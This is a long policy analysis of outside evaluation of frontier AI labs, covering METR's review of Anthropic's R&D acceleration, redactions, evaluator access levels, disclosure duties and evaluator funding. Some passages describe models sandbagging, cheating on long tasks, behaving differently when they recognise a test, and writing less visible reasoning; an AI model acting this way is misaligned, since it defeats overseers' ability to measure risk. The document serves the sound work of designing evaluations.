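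On the threshold, Anthropic acknowledged in the public report that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which was less firm. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." From figures in the same document, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

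The public sentence was literally accurate, since 1.97 is less than two. But nobody can measure the speed of research to within a few per cent, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". More seriously, the public version omitted Anthropic's own doubt. Its readers would have thought the question settled for the moment, when the company thought it plausible that the threshold had been crossed. Without METR's review, the public might never have learned how close the call was.

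### What METR saw between August and October

METR's second assessment was much more thorough. Its staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, with the effort of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and headcount, internal surveys, and historical data on training efficiency. Anthropic assigned two of its researchers to help, and METR thought these two probably knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring the acceleration.

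Anthropic withheld some information it considered too sensitive to share with METR, and interviews could not cover certain topics. Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it audited Anthropic's measurements and had no test results of its own for those models.

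METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how quickly scores rose across successive Anthropic models before and after October 2025. It included models the company had never released, dating them by when most employees could use them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three, Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training finished between July and October. The data from public models alone could be explained by a single jump in scores, but the unreleased models made a lasting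 change of pace look more likely.

The results depended heavily on the choice of method:

| Acceleration | How METR reached it |
|---|---|
| 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | Main analysis of Anthropic's benchmark scores |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | Other reasonable choices in analysing the scores |
| 1.4 times | Analysis that included models from all developers |
| About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise | Overall judgement, including evidence it could not publish |

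The main analysis's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only uncertainty about each model's score, not about which models belong in the comparison or how difficulty varies across the benchmark tasks. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions about difficulty fitted the data roughly equally well, so the true uncertainty is wider than the interval.

The lower figure of 1.4 could arise if Anthropic's earlier figures were understated, or if the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR used March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, so if Anthropic was unusually slow in that period, the later increase looks bigger than it was. All the figures concern tasks with clear instructions and gradable results, and METR was unsure how far the gains carried over to messier tasks.

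### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to build a model, did not explain the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. By October 2026 METR attributed most of the increase to AI, perhaps 80%. That figure was a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff had reached no consensus.

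Some of the evidence was self-reported. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. In informal Slack polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these answers little weight, which is consistent with its doubts about the survey in May. Even if the answers were accurate, ten experiments that were quick to prepare may still have to wait for the same computers, and they may all fail.

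The division between AI and other causes also affects what "a factor of 2" means. Benzinga understood Anthropic's August statement as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI, whereas METR's headline figure is a comparison with Anthropic's own past pace. Suppose, following METR's October estimates, that research runs at twice the old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one, so AI speeds up the work by a factor of about 1.7. Anthropic could then truthfully say that AI had not doubled the speed of its research, even though the overall pace had doubled. An outside body would have to choose one comparison in advance, because two honest assessors using different ones could disagree about whether the threshold had been crossed.

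METR did not think the models were yet making highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of training, but researchers reported early signs that they soon might. METR saw no evidence that a bottleneck in computing power, data or new algorithms would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more information arrived, and it warned that it might have missed some. Bottlenecks bear directly on "expect", since a developer that sees no obstacle has more reason to forecast a doubling.

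### METR's view of the July models

METR published two documents on 5 November: the acceleration assessment and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review examined whether Anthropic had been right in August about the models it had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. It considered it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time", although most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not.

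Those two judgements are consistent, because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. A developer that waits for high risk before declaring the threshold crossed loses the benefit of the warning. But a company can easily confuse the two judgements, reasoning that a model that isn't yet dangerous can't have crossed an important threshold. Whoever makes the determination would do well to record them separately.

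METR also did not reach a verdict. The researchers thought it was possible that the threshold had been crossed but, for the most part, less likely than not. A body responsible for deciding would have had to answer yes or no on the same evidence, or at least have a rule for handling "plausible". METR had no such duty, so it could report its doubts.

Most of METR's team, but not everyone, endorsed the estimate of roughly double the old rate for October. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and described the investigation as her colleagues' work, went further. In a comment quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors), she said that, from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. She didn't say by which date,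 and the October evidence for a crossing was stronger than the July evidence, so her remark may not conflict with the review.

### The missing evidence

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. The published version, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

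Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public. METR could disclose that there were redactions and say whether its findings depended on them significantly. It used this right fully and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The redacted material included estimates of progress in algorithms, important intermediate measurements, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

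Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing what was driving the acceleration could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR described.

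The second reason is serious. A working method for speeding up AI research shouldn't be published, and anyone designing an outside body should expect to keep some of its evidence secret. But that doesn't mean the developer should choose what to remove, especially when it is so hard to tell whether a detail would endanger the public or just help a competitor. The need for secrecy also doesn't justify withholding the evidence from a second group of reviewers, sworn to secrecy, who could check the first group's reasoning.

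Even these terms were better than METR's earlier ones. As late as 20 October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto its publication too, though Anthropic removed nothing. The later embedded team described in CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* works under a separate agreement with narrower redaction rights. METR itself pointed out that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, a risk that any evaluator dependent on invitations has to consider each time it writes a report.

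### Three statements by Anthropic

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. In its prospectus of 2 November, three days before METR published, it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, a large change from August's "not yet". Companies can be liable to investors for serious misstatements or omissions in a US prospectus, so they have a reason to list dangers that might not materialise. The wording may therefore reflect the caution of Anthropic's lawyers as well as the opinion of its researchers.

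On 9 November, Anthropic judged in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, but acknowledged uncertainty. The next day, in another filing related to the share sale, it said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

The two statements can both be true under "observe or expect", because a particular model may fall short while the company forecasts that its successors will bring about a doubling. METR's review addressed a separate question, about the models Anthropic had on 15 July. Anthropic could therefore announce that it had met the threshold in November without conceding that it might have done so in July. The filing did not resolve METR's doubt about the August report.

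This makes it harder to tie safeguards to a determination. A developer knows which model to protect if a particular model crosses the threshold, but if the developer crosses it based on a forecast, someone still has to decide which current systems need stronger protection and from when. Anthropic's rule on compulsory outside review has the same problem, because it applies to reports covering a model that the company has found to be over this threshold. It is at least debatable whether a finding about future models would trigger the rule.

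McCandlish had promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including new steps to strengthen safety and security and an account of where the company stood against its policy. The version of the policy in force did not require the company to stop as a result of the determination.

### Did METR's review cause the determination?

The timing suggests it might have. Anthropic had to read METR's report before it could redact it, so its managers knew what METR thought before the public did, and may have known when they approved the prospectus. McCandlish, who is also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and one of the two people who make its final decisions under the policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic would have found it hard to repeat "not yet by a factor of 2" after METR published.

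Anthropic also had several reasons to reach the same finding on its own. Its private estimate of the speed-up was already close to two times in August, and it finished training at least two more models afterwards. The estimates in its system cards also rose, according to thezvi, from at least 1.5 times for Claude Opus 5.5 in September to around 1.7 times for a later Haiku model. The share sale would have required the company to tell investors about its risks even if METR had never visited. Anthropic said it based the determination on what it expected of future models, while METR's review of the August report covered July.

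The most likely account, to my reader's inconvenience, is a mixture that outsiders cannot separate.

Dated records of when Anthropic's decision-makers received METR's draft and what they believed beforehand would largely settle the question, but those records belong to Anthropic.

The agreement between METR and Anthropic is also weaker confirmation than it appears. METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions, but nearly all its data on the unreleased models came from Anthropic, so it could have repeated any mistake in the company's scores or records. METR added a second interpretation of the same numbers and reported that Anthropic's private account was less certain than its public one. That finding holds whether or not Anthropic later changed its position.

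If Anthropic had held to its August finding, METR could only have published its disagreement. It had no power to declare the threshold crossed, set a deadline for a response or require safeguards based on its conclusion. METR was involved because Anthropic had invited it, months before the result was known. A developer with more to hide could have invited no one, and its own finding that the threshold had not yet been crossed would then have been the only assessment on record.

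## Getting the evidence: model access and what only the developer knows

One threshold concerns the pace of Anthropic's research, which METR could estimate without using the company's unreleased models. Most thresholds concern what a model can do, so an outside body has to test the model to apply them. The findings depend on which version the developer provides, what the testers may do with it, and what the developer knows but doesn't tell them.

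The EU's Code of Practice promises outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) tried to fill this gap in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* by classifying access to the model, information about it and time to test it.

### What each kind of access can settle

A positive result is convincing at any level of access. If testers get a model to break into a hardened system, they have shown that it can. A negative result is weaker evidence, because a capable model can fail a test for many reasons, and testers need deeper access to rule them out.

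Testers with only the public interface can establish what customers can do with a released model. That isn't enough to show that the model falls short of a threshold, because refusals and safety filters hide some of its abilities and query limits keep the samples small. Their tests also come too late to inform safeguards that should apply before release.

Developers can instead provide a version without the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. They can also switch off the classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous questions and answers. Testers can then tell whether a model is unable to help with a weapon or is only blocked by its safeguards. Otherwise they may mistake good safeguards for low capability, which becomes a serious error once somebody finds a way round the safeguards. But even with this access, testers see only the answers to the questions they thought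 to ask.

Many leading models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Testers who can read this text, called the chain of thought, have a better chance of telling whether a model scored low because the task was too hard or because it declined to try. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, OpenAI recently changed its models' design so that they can think for longer before writing each piece of the text, which may leave less of it for a human to check.

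Testers who are allowed to fine-tune the model, which means training it further, can look for abilities that prompts don't bring out. They train it on examples of the dangerous task and measure how much it improves. This gives a better estimate of the most the model could do, which matters if customers can fine-tune it or if someone might steal it and fine-tune it. Without fine-tuning, a negative finding applies only to the model as the developer trained it.

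Charnock and colleagues group fine-tuning with access to the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word. The probabilities help testers assess rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, testers who collect 1,000 answers have about a 90% chance of seeing none. With the probabilities, they can calculate how likely a particular dangerous answer is without waiting for it to appear, although they still have to guess its wording.

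Access to a model's internals lets testers see and change the numbers that pass through its network as it works. They can look for patterns associated with lying, or disturb the network to see whether a hidden ability emerges. Without this access, they could miss consistent sandbagging, where a model always performs below its ability on purpose. These methods have worked best on models that developers have published in full. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had piloted the methods on a closed model.

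Testers can see how fast an ability is growing by comparing earlier checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. They need to know this when a threshold covers abilities the developer expects as well as those it observes. If testers have only one version, they can't measure a trend, and they may not notice if the developer changes the model substantially between the test and the release.

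Company records and staff can show whether the developer's own tests were sound and whether it has worrying results that it hasn't shared. They are the main source of evidence on whether a threshold about the speed of research has been crossed. Testers without access to these records and staff don't know the best result the developer has obtained.

One kind of access rarely makes up for the lack of another. Full details of the training data probably won't reveal a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger. Testers with only a week can't make much use of either the training data or the model's internals.

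### Levels of access and levels of assurance

Charnock and colleagues combine these kinds of access into three levels:

| Level | What evaluators receive | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to the model, including checkpoints and versions without safeguards; its chain of thought; basic information; at least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, word probabilities and a detailed description of the developer's test methods | Significant jumps in capability |
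| AL3 | AL2 plus the model's internals, full internal test reports and more than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the results |

Determining whether a model has crossed a threshold belongs in the bottom row almost by definition, because release can depend on the answer. Charnock and colleagues read the Code as requiring at least AL1 and consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for leading developers, but they admit the Code can be read differently.

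In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of confidence in an audit's conclusions, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which cover whole companies as well as models. They regard AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. At this level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, auditors use more private information, rely less on the company's word and look more broadly at how it manages risk. At AAL-3 they assume even less, and at AAL-4 they can rule out significant deception by the company.

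The two highest levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for leading models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. METR's autumn work at Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, including staff interviews and a good deal of private data, but METR still had to trust the company's numbers. A body making determinations now would have to accept that a developer could deceive it, and would need some other way to discourage deception.

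### What outside testers have received

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, collected the terms under which outsiders tested the leading models of 2025, mostly from the companies' own survey answers. The table's duration for Anthropic comes from Charnock and colleagues.

| Developer and model | Deepest access reported | Longest test period | Terms of publication |
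|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Early version of the model | A week or less | After company review, with possible redactions |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Version without refusals or filters | Two to three weeks | Company approval for tests before release |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Safety filters off | Three to five weeks | Company staff rated the harms and wrote internal reports |
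| xAI, Grok 4 | Version without refusals or filters | More than five weeks | After company review, with possible redactions |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Version without refusals or filters | Not stated | Free to publish after release |

The institute found no mention of outside tests for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

The most generous entries are also the hardest to check. xAI did not name its testers, so nobody can ask them what they received. Charnock and colleagues found no public evidence that any company had allowed more than 20 business days. Z.ai's tester was a research academy under a Chinese government ministry. Outside tests of GPT-5 finished after OpenAI had deployed it widely among its own staff, which would be too late for a threshold like Critical that requires safeguards during development.

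Government institutes saw more of the safeguards than most private testers did. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American institutes several versions of their safety classifiers and details of known weaknesses.

Access widened in 2026. In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside their own companies. METR, the evaluator, stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

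For a test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought (METR, 2026). It also supplied a setup guide for its Codex software and answers to a risk questionnaire. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, examine some of its internal records.

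The largest change came in October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the six researchers received company computers, office space and the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use. Staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. A week later, OpenAI said it had run a pilot with embedded researchers from METR and Redwood.

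In about a year, outside evaluators went from using a model briefly to working inside the company. Public accounts describe much less progress on access to fine-tuning and model internals, though Anthropic's embedded team may have both through the company's tools. Companies still grant all this access voluntarily, and CNBC (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying there are "as yet, no standards" for what embedded evaluators should see.

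### Security and trade secrets

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit what they share with evaluators. A malicious evaluator could use a model without safeguards to help carry out a cyberattack, and attackers could use a leaked list of weaknesses in the classifiers to get past them. Evaluators can use word probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its design. With access to its internals, they might recover some of its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Someone who evaluates several companies may also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.

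Charnock and colleagues reply that most deep tests don't require the developer to hand over the model. Evaluators can send commands to a copy that stays on the developer's servers, or work on site, using accounts that expire and log every action. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement. They point out that companies already open their private records to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems.

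The comparison with financial auditing is good but incomplete, because an auditor seldom learns how to build the client's product, whereas an evaluator who knows why a model improved could be very useful to a competitor. Logging an evaluator's access doesn't erase what they learned. Technical methods that let evaluators run a test without seeing the secrets would help, but they still need to become more efficient and less burdensome.

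Developers also object that outside tests take scarce staff time and can delay a release. Standard terms and a single liaison officer would reduce the work. Some delay is unavoidable if the test is to inform the decision to release.

These objections are strongest for weights and architecture, and much weaker for the chain of thought, checkpoints and the developer's own test results, which a small team could examine on site. Architecture still matters to evaluators, though, because a model's design affects how much of its reasoning it writes down. Evaluators who aren't allowed to ask about the design should at least get a reliable answer about whether the written reasoning is still a good guide to what the model is doing.

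### What the developer still knows

A developer with unreleased models knows things that tests of its public models wouldn't show, and an outside body can't ask to test a model it doesn't know exists. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic was higher than the company's published figure because METR had counted newer models that Anthropic hadn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

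The developer is usually also better at elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. It has used the model for months and builds the harness, the software that gives the model tools and manages its work on long tasks.

Charnock and colleagues point out that the choice of harness can significantly change the same model's performance. For example, a model might score 60% on a test with an evaluator's standard harness and 90% with the developer's own.

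If the threshold were 80%, the higher score would put the model above it and the lower score would put it below. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies, but the higher score is the better guide for a capability threshold because it is closer to the most the model can do. A deciding body would need the developer's best set-up and time to try to improve on it. OpenAI's Codex guide for METR was a step towards this.

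Whoever chooses the scoring rules can also largely determine the result. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the estimate rose above 270 hours, beyond the range METR considers reliable, if those attempts counted as successes.

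A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, said this might partly explain Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception. Testers can vary the scenario to see whether the behaviour changes, as the UK AI Security Institute did with the same model. Comparing the results with the model's behaviour in ordinary use would help, but the developer holds the records of that use.

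Even an honest developer chooses which version of a model to give evaluators and which results to mention. It can report only the scores obtained with safeguards on, or supply a version that differs from the one it later releases. It often also controls what the public learns afterwards, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's evidence.

### Making developers disclose what they know

A legal duty to disclose would deal with the simplest of these problems. It could require developers to report unreleased models, internal test results and serious incidents without waiting for the deciding body to ask. It would still not cover anything the developer had not measured or written down. A developer could also obstruct the review while complying, for example by sending 10,000 pages two days before the deadline.

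Signed attestations are cheaper and reveal fewer secrets. In 2025 OpenAI attested to METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. A statement like that lets an outsider rely on results it hasn't seen, but its value depends on the wording. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" was true and left out the company's own doubts. For a threshold determination, a named executive should have to state:

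- every advanced model the company has trained, released or not, and when training ended;
- the highest score any internal team has obtained on each relevant test, and the set-up that produced it;
- the company's best estimate of how close the model is to the threshold, with the range it considers plausible;
- any result or internal disagreement suggesting that the model has crossed the threshold;
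- any difference between the version tested and the version in use.

False attestations need to carry a penalty. California's SB 53 bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The fine is small compared with the cost of delaying a major model. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which protects developers who make honest mistakes but makes slanted estimates hard to punish. A prosecutor would also have to prove that the statement was false, using evidence that the company holds.

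Evidence known only to the developer often comes from its employees. In interviews, they can say which tests their colleagues distrust or mention results that were never reported. But the developer can limit what they reveal by choosing the interviewees and excluding topics, and employees may be careful anyway because they depend on it for their salary and shares.

SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious risks from retaliation if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public, or a breach of the law. The protection covers reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with the authority to deal with the problem. It doesn't cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR.

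### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* traces the dismissals to a leak inquiry. On 1 September The Information had reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking.

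Investigators suspected the three of passing details of OpenAI's model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood, whom METR had contracted to help analyse the agents' logs. They asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had exchanged disappearing messages with him on the encrypted messaging app Signal.

OpenAI says the three researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, denies that the dismissals were about "raising safety concerns or speaking out". KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR each had violated its policies more than once, and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI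 also said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information. Korbak says OpenAI told him, without putting it in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared a safety proposal with Greenblatt, but says OpenAI had authorised the conversation and that he removed company secrets first.

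Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and ignored her request to remove that access, and when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, and both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, and Understanding AI notes that a company that had punished staff for raising concerns would have good reason to deny it. Only the researchers' word supports their version of what OpenAI told them, and many employers would object to staff using an unapproved app to send disappearing messages about work.

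The effect on other staff doesn't depend on who is right. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. He isn't a neutral witness, but the fear would be reasonable in anyone who didn't know what was allowed. The three researchers asked OpenAI, in a letter quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

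Written rules would help whichever account is true. If the researchers were careless with secrets, an approved channel would have given them a safer way to talk to Greenblatt. If OpenAI punished them for candour, a list of subjects that staff may always discuss with evaluators would have made the punishment harder to disguise. The deciding body should run the channel and keep its own record of who said what, because an employer that controls the channel can also watch who uses it. A law creating this body could add it to the list of recipients to whom employees may safely report.

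## Finding and paying people who can judge

Access to a model and its developer's records is little use to a deciding body whose staff can't run the tests or interpret the results. A determination takes at least four kinds of skill:

- Evaluation design. Someone has to turn a threshold's wording into tasks and scoring rules, and notice when a model has passed by cheating.
- Machine learning engineering. Someone has to draw out the model's best performance and run the tests at scale. METR (2026) advertised for an engineer with at least eight years' experience of cloud systems to help it run many thousands of test environments at once.
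- Statistics. Someone has to work out how many attempts a test needs and how far the results could be wrong. METR's critique of Anthropic's 16-person survey was largely work of this kind.
- Knowledge of the threat. A virologist knows which laboratory steps defeat beginners, and an experienced penetration tester knows which defences stop real intruders. An AI researcher can tell whether faster coding actually speeds up research.

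Few organisations have all four. In its May review of Anthropic's risk report, METR said it lacked the expertise to compare AI research with fields such as biological weapons and cybersecurity, which most of the other thresholds cover. The nonprofit SecureBio specialises in biology. A deciding body would probably need permanent engineers and statisticians, and would call in threat specialists for each case, as the WHO calls in experts from its roster.

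### Why a biology score is not enough

OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry covers a model that could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. A written test measures the model's knowledge but not whether a novice could use it, and the evidence on that is mixed.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites two studies. In one, non-experts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for producing a virus in a laboratory, compared with people who had only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the AI group would have. In the other, 153 people did laboratory work themselves, and access to models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed its stages.

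Someone might declare the threshold crossed after seeing only the first result, or rule it out after seeing only the second. A virologist could say where good written plans fail in the lab, and whether an attacker could hire somebody to get past those points. A statistician would ask how large an effect the trial could have missed. A trial with 153 participants could easily miss a doubling of the success rate if only a handful of people in either group finish. An engineer would ask whether results from mid-2025 models still hold for the model under review.

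CSIS recommends that evaluators specify who the attacker is, what the attacker already has, which obstacle the model removes and which remain. A trained scientist with a laboratory may gain a lot from a model that hardly helps a novice, so the same score can support different findings depending on how the threshold is worded.

### How many people there are

METR had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. By August 2026 it had 35, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), which cites a Business Insider interview with METR's founder, Beth Barnes. In October CNBC put the number at fewer than 50.

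METR's income has grown much faster than its staff. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, and in August 2026 it announced that it had secured around $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026) lists researcher salaries of $285,548 to $503,116 a year. Paying 45 people $400,000 each, roughly the middle of that range, would cost $18 million a year, so the new commitments would cover nearly four years of salaries if METR had no computing or other costs.

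Barnes told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needed but was limited by talent. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* also reports that the number of people able to do this work isn't growing fast enough. Yet METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes strong candidate interest and hires from leading doctoral programmes. METR seems to have plenty of applicants, but too few who can already do the work.

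The work also takes a lot of people. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes one embedded team of six. Teams of the same size at OpenAI, Google and Meta would bring the total to 24, about half of METR's staff, counting those who don't do research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a single November update on publicly available models, needed eleven contributors.

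CNBC groups Apollo Research and Transluce with METR as small evaluators. Vals AI, which builds tests for particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million. More commercial investment is likely, but building tests of how well a model does accounting or legal work won't necessarily train anyone to assess a weapons threshold.

Figures for the government bodies are older and harder to compare. Britain gave the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute £100 million in 2023. In 2025 the institute advertised research posts at up to about £145,000, well below the bottom of METR's range. The US Congress set aside up to $10 million for its American counterpart in 2024. The EU AI Office, which opened that year, planned for about 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators, and only one of its five units dealt with AI safety.

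These bodies also rely on some of the same experts. METR works with the UK institute and has a contract to advise the EU AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI systems. Their combined headcount would therefore overstate how many separate teams could check one another.

The leading developers have thousands of employees and have raised tens of billions of dollars. METR says its base salaries are competitive with theirs, but developers also pay in shares, and METR can't match that. An employee with $2 million in shares gains $1 million, about twice METR's top salary, if the company's value rises by half. Some people will give that up for work they think matters more, but a deciding body shouldn't plan on finding hundreds of them.

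Higher pay would also be slow to produce more experts, because the field is still working out its methods. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that researchers can't yet evaluate even the simplest kind of AI effectively. A new body could hire good biologists and statisticians fairly quickly, but it would have to train many of its evaluators itself.

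### Who pays, and who can stop paying

| Source of money | Who could withdraw it | Effect on independence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer fees | The company under assessment | Poor. An unwelcome finding could cost the evaluator its next contract. |
| Free use of models | The company under assessment | Poor. The evaluator could still pay its staff but might have nothing to test. |
| Philanthropy | Donors | Good, if the donors have no stake in a developer and no single donor dominates. |
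| Government grants | Ministers or legislators | Good against developers, weaker against politicians. |
| Industry levy | Whoever can change the law | Strong, if developers can't choose the evaluator or withhold payment. |
| Pooled fund | Contributors, unless a contract or law binds them | Strong, if contributors commit for years and don't choose the evaluator. |

Anthropic has chosen to pay Accenture directly. Faculty, the consulting firm's specialist AI business, is supplying embedded evaluators. In a blog post quoted by CNBC, Anthropic said it would pay directly because the work was urgent. Urgency is a fair reason to pay evaluators this way in a pilot, but a bad one when they are determining whether an AI has crossed a capability threshold.

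In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares such arrangements with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, says in the same article that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

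Evaluators who charge nothing can have the same worry. METR takes no money from AI companies, but NPR reports that METR discloses an incentive to keep a "cordial relationship with AI companies" because it uses their models for free and works on unreleased ones. Money alone would not solve the problem. A body with a decent budget could pay the normal price to use released models, but it couldn't buy access to unreleased ones from an unwilling developer.

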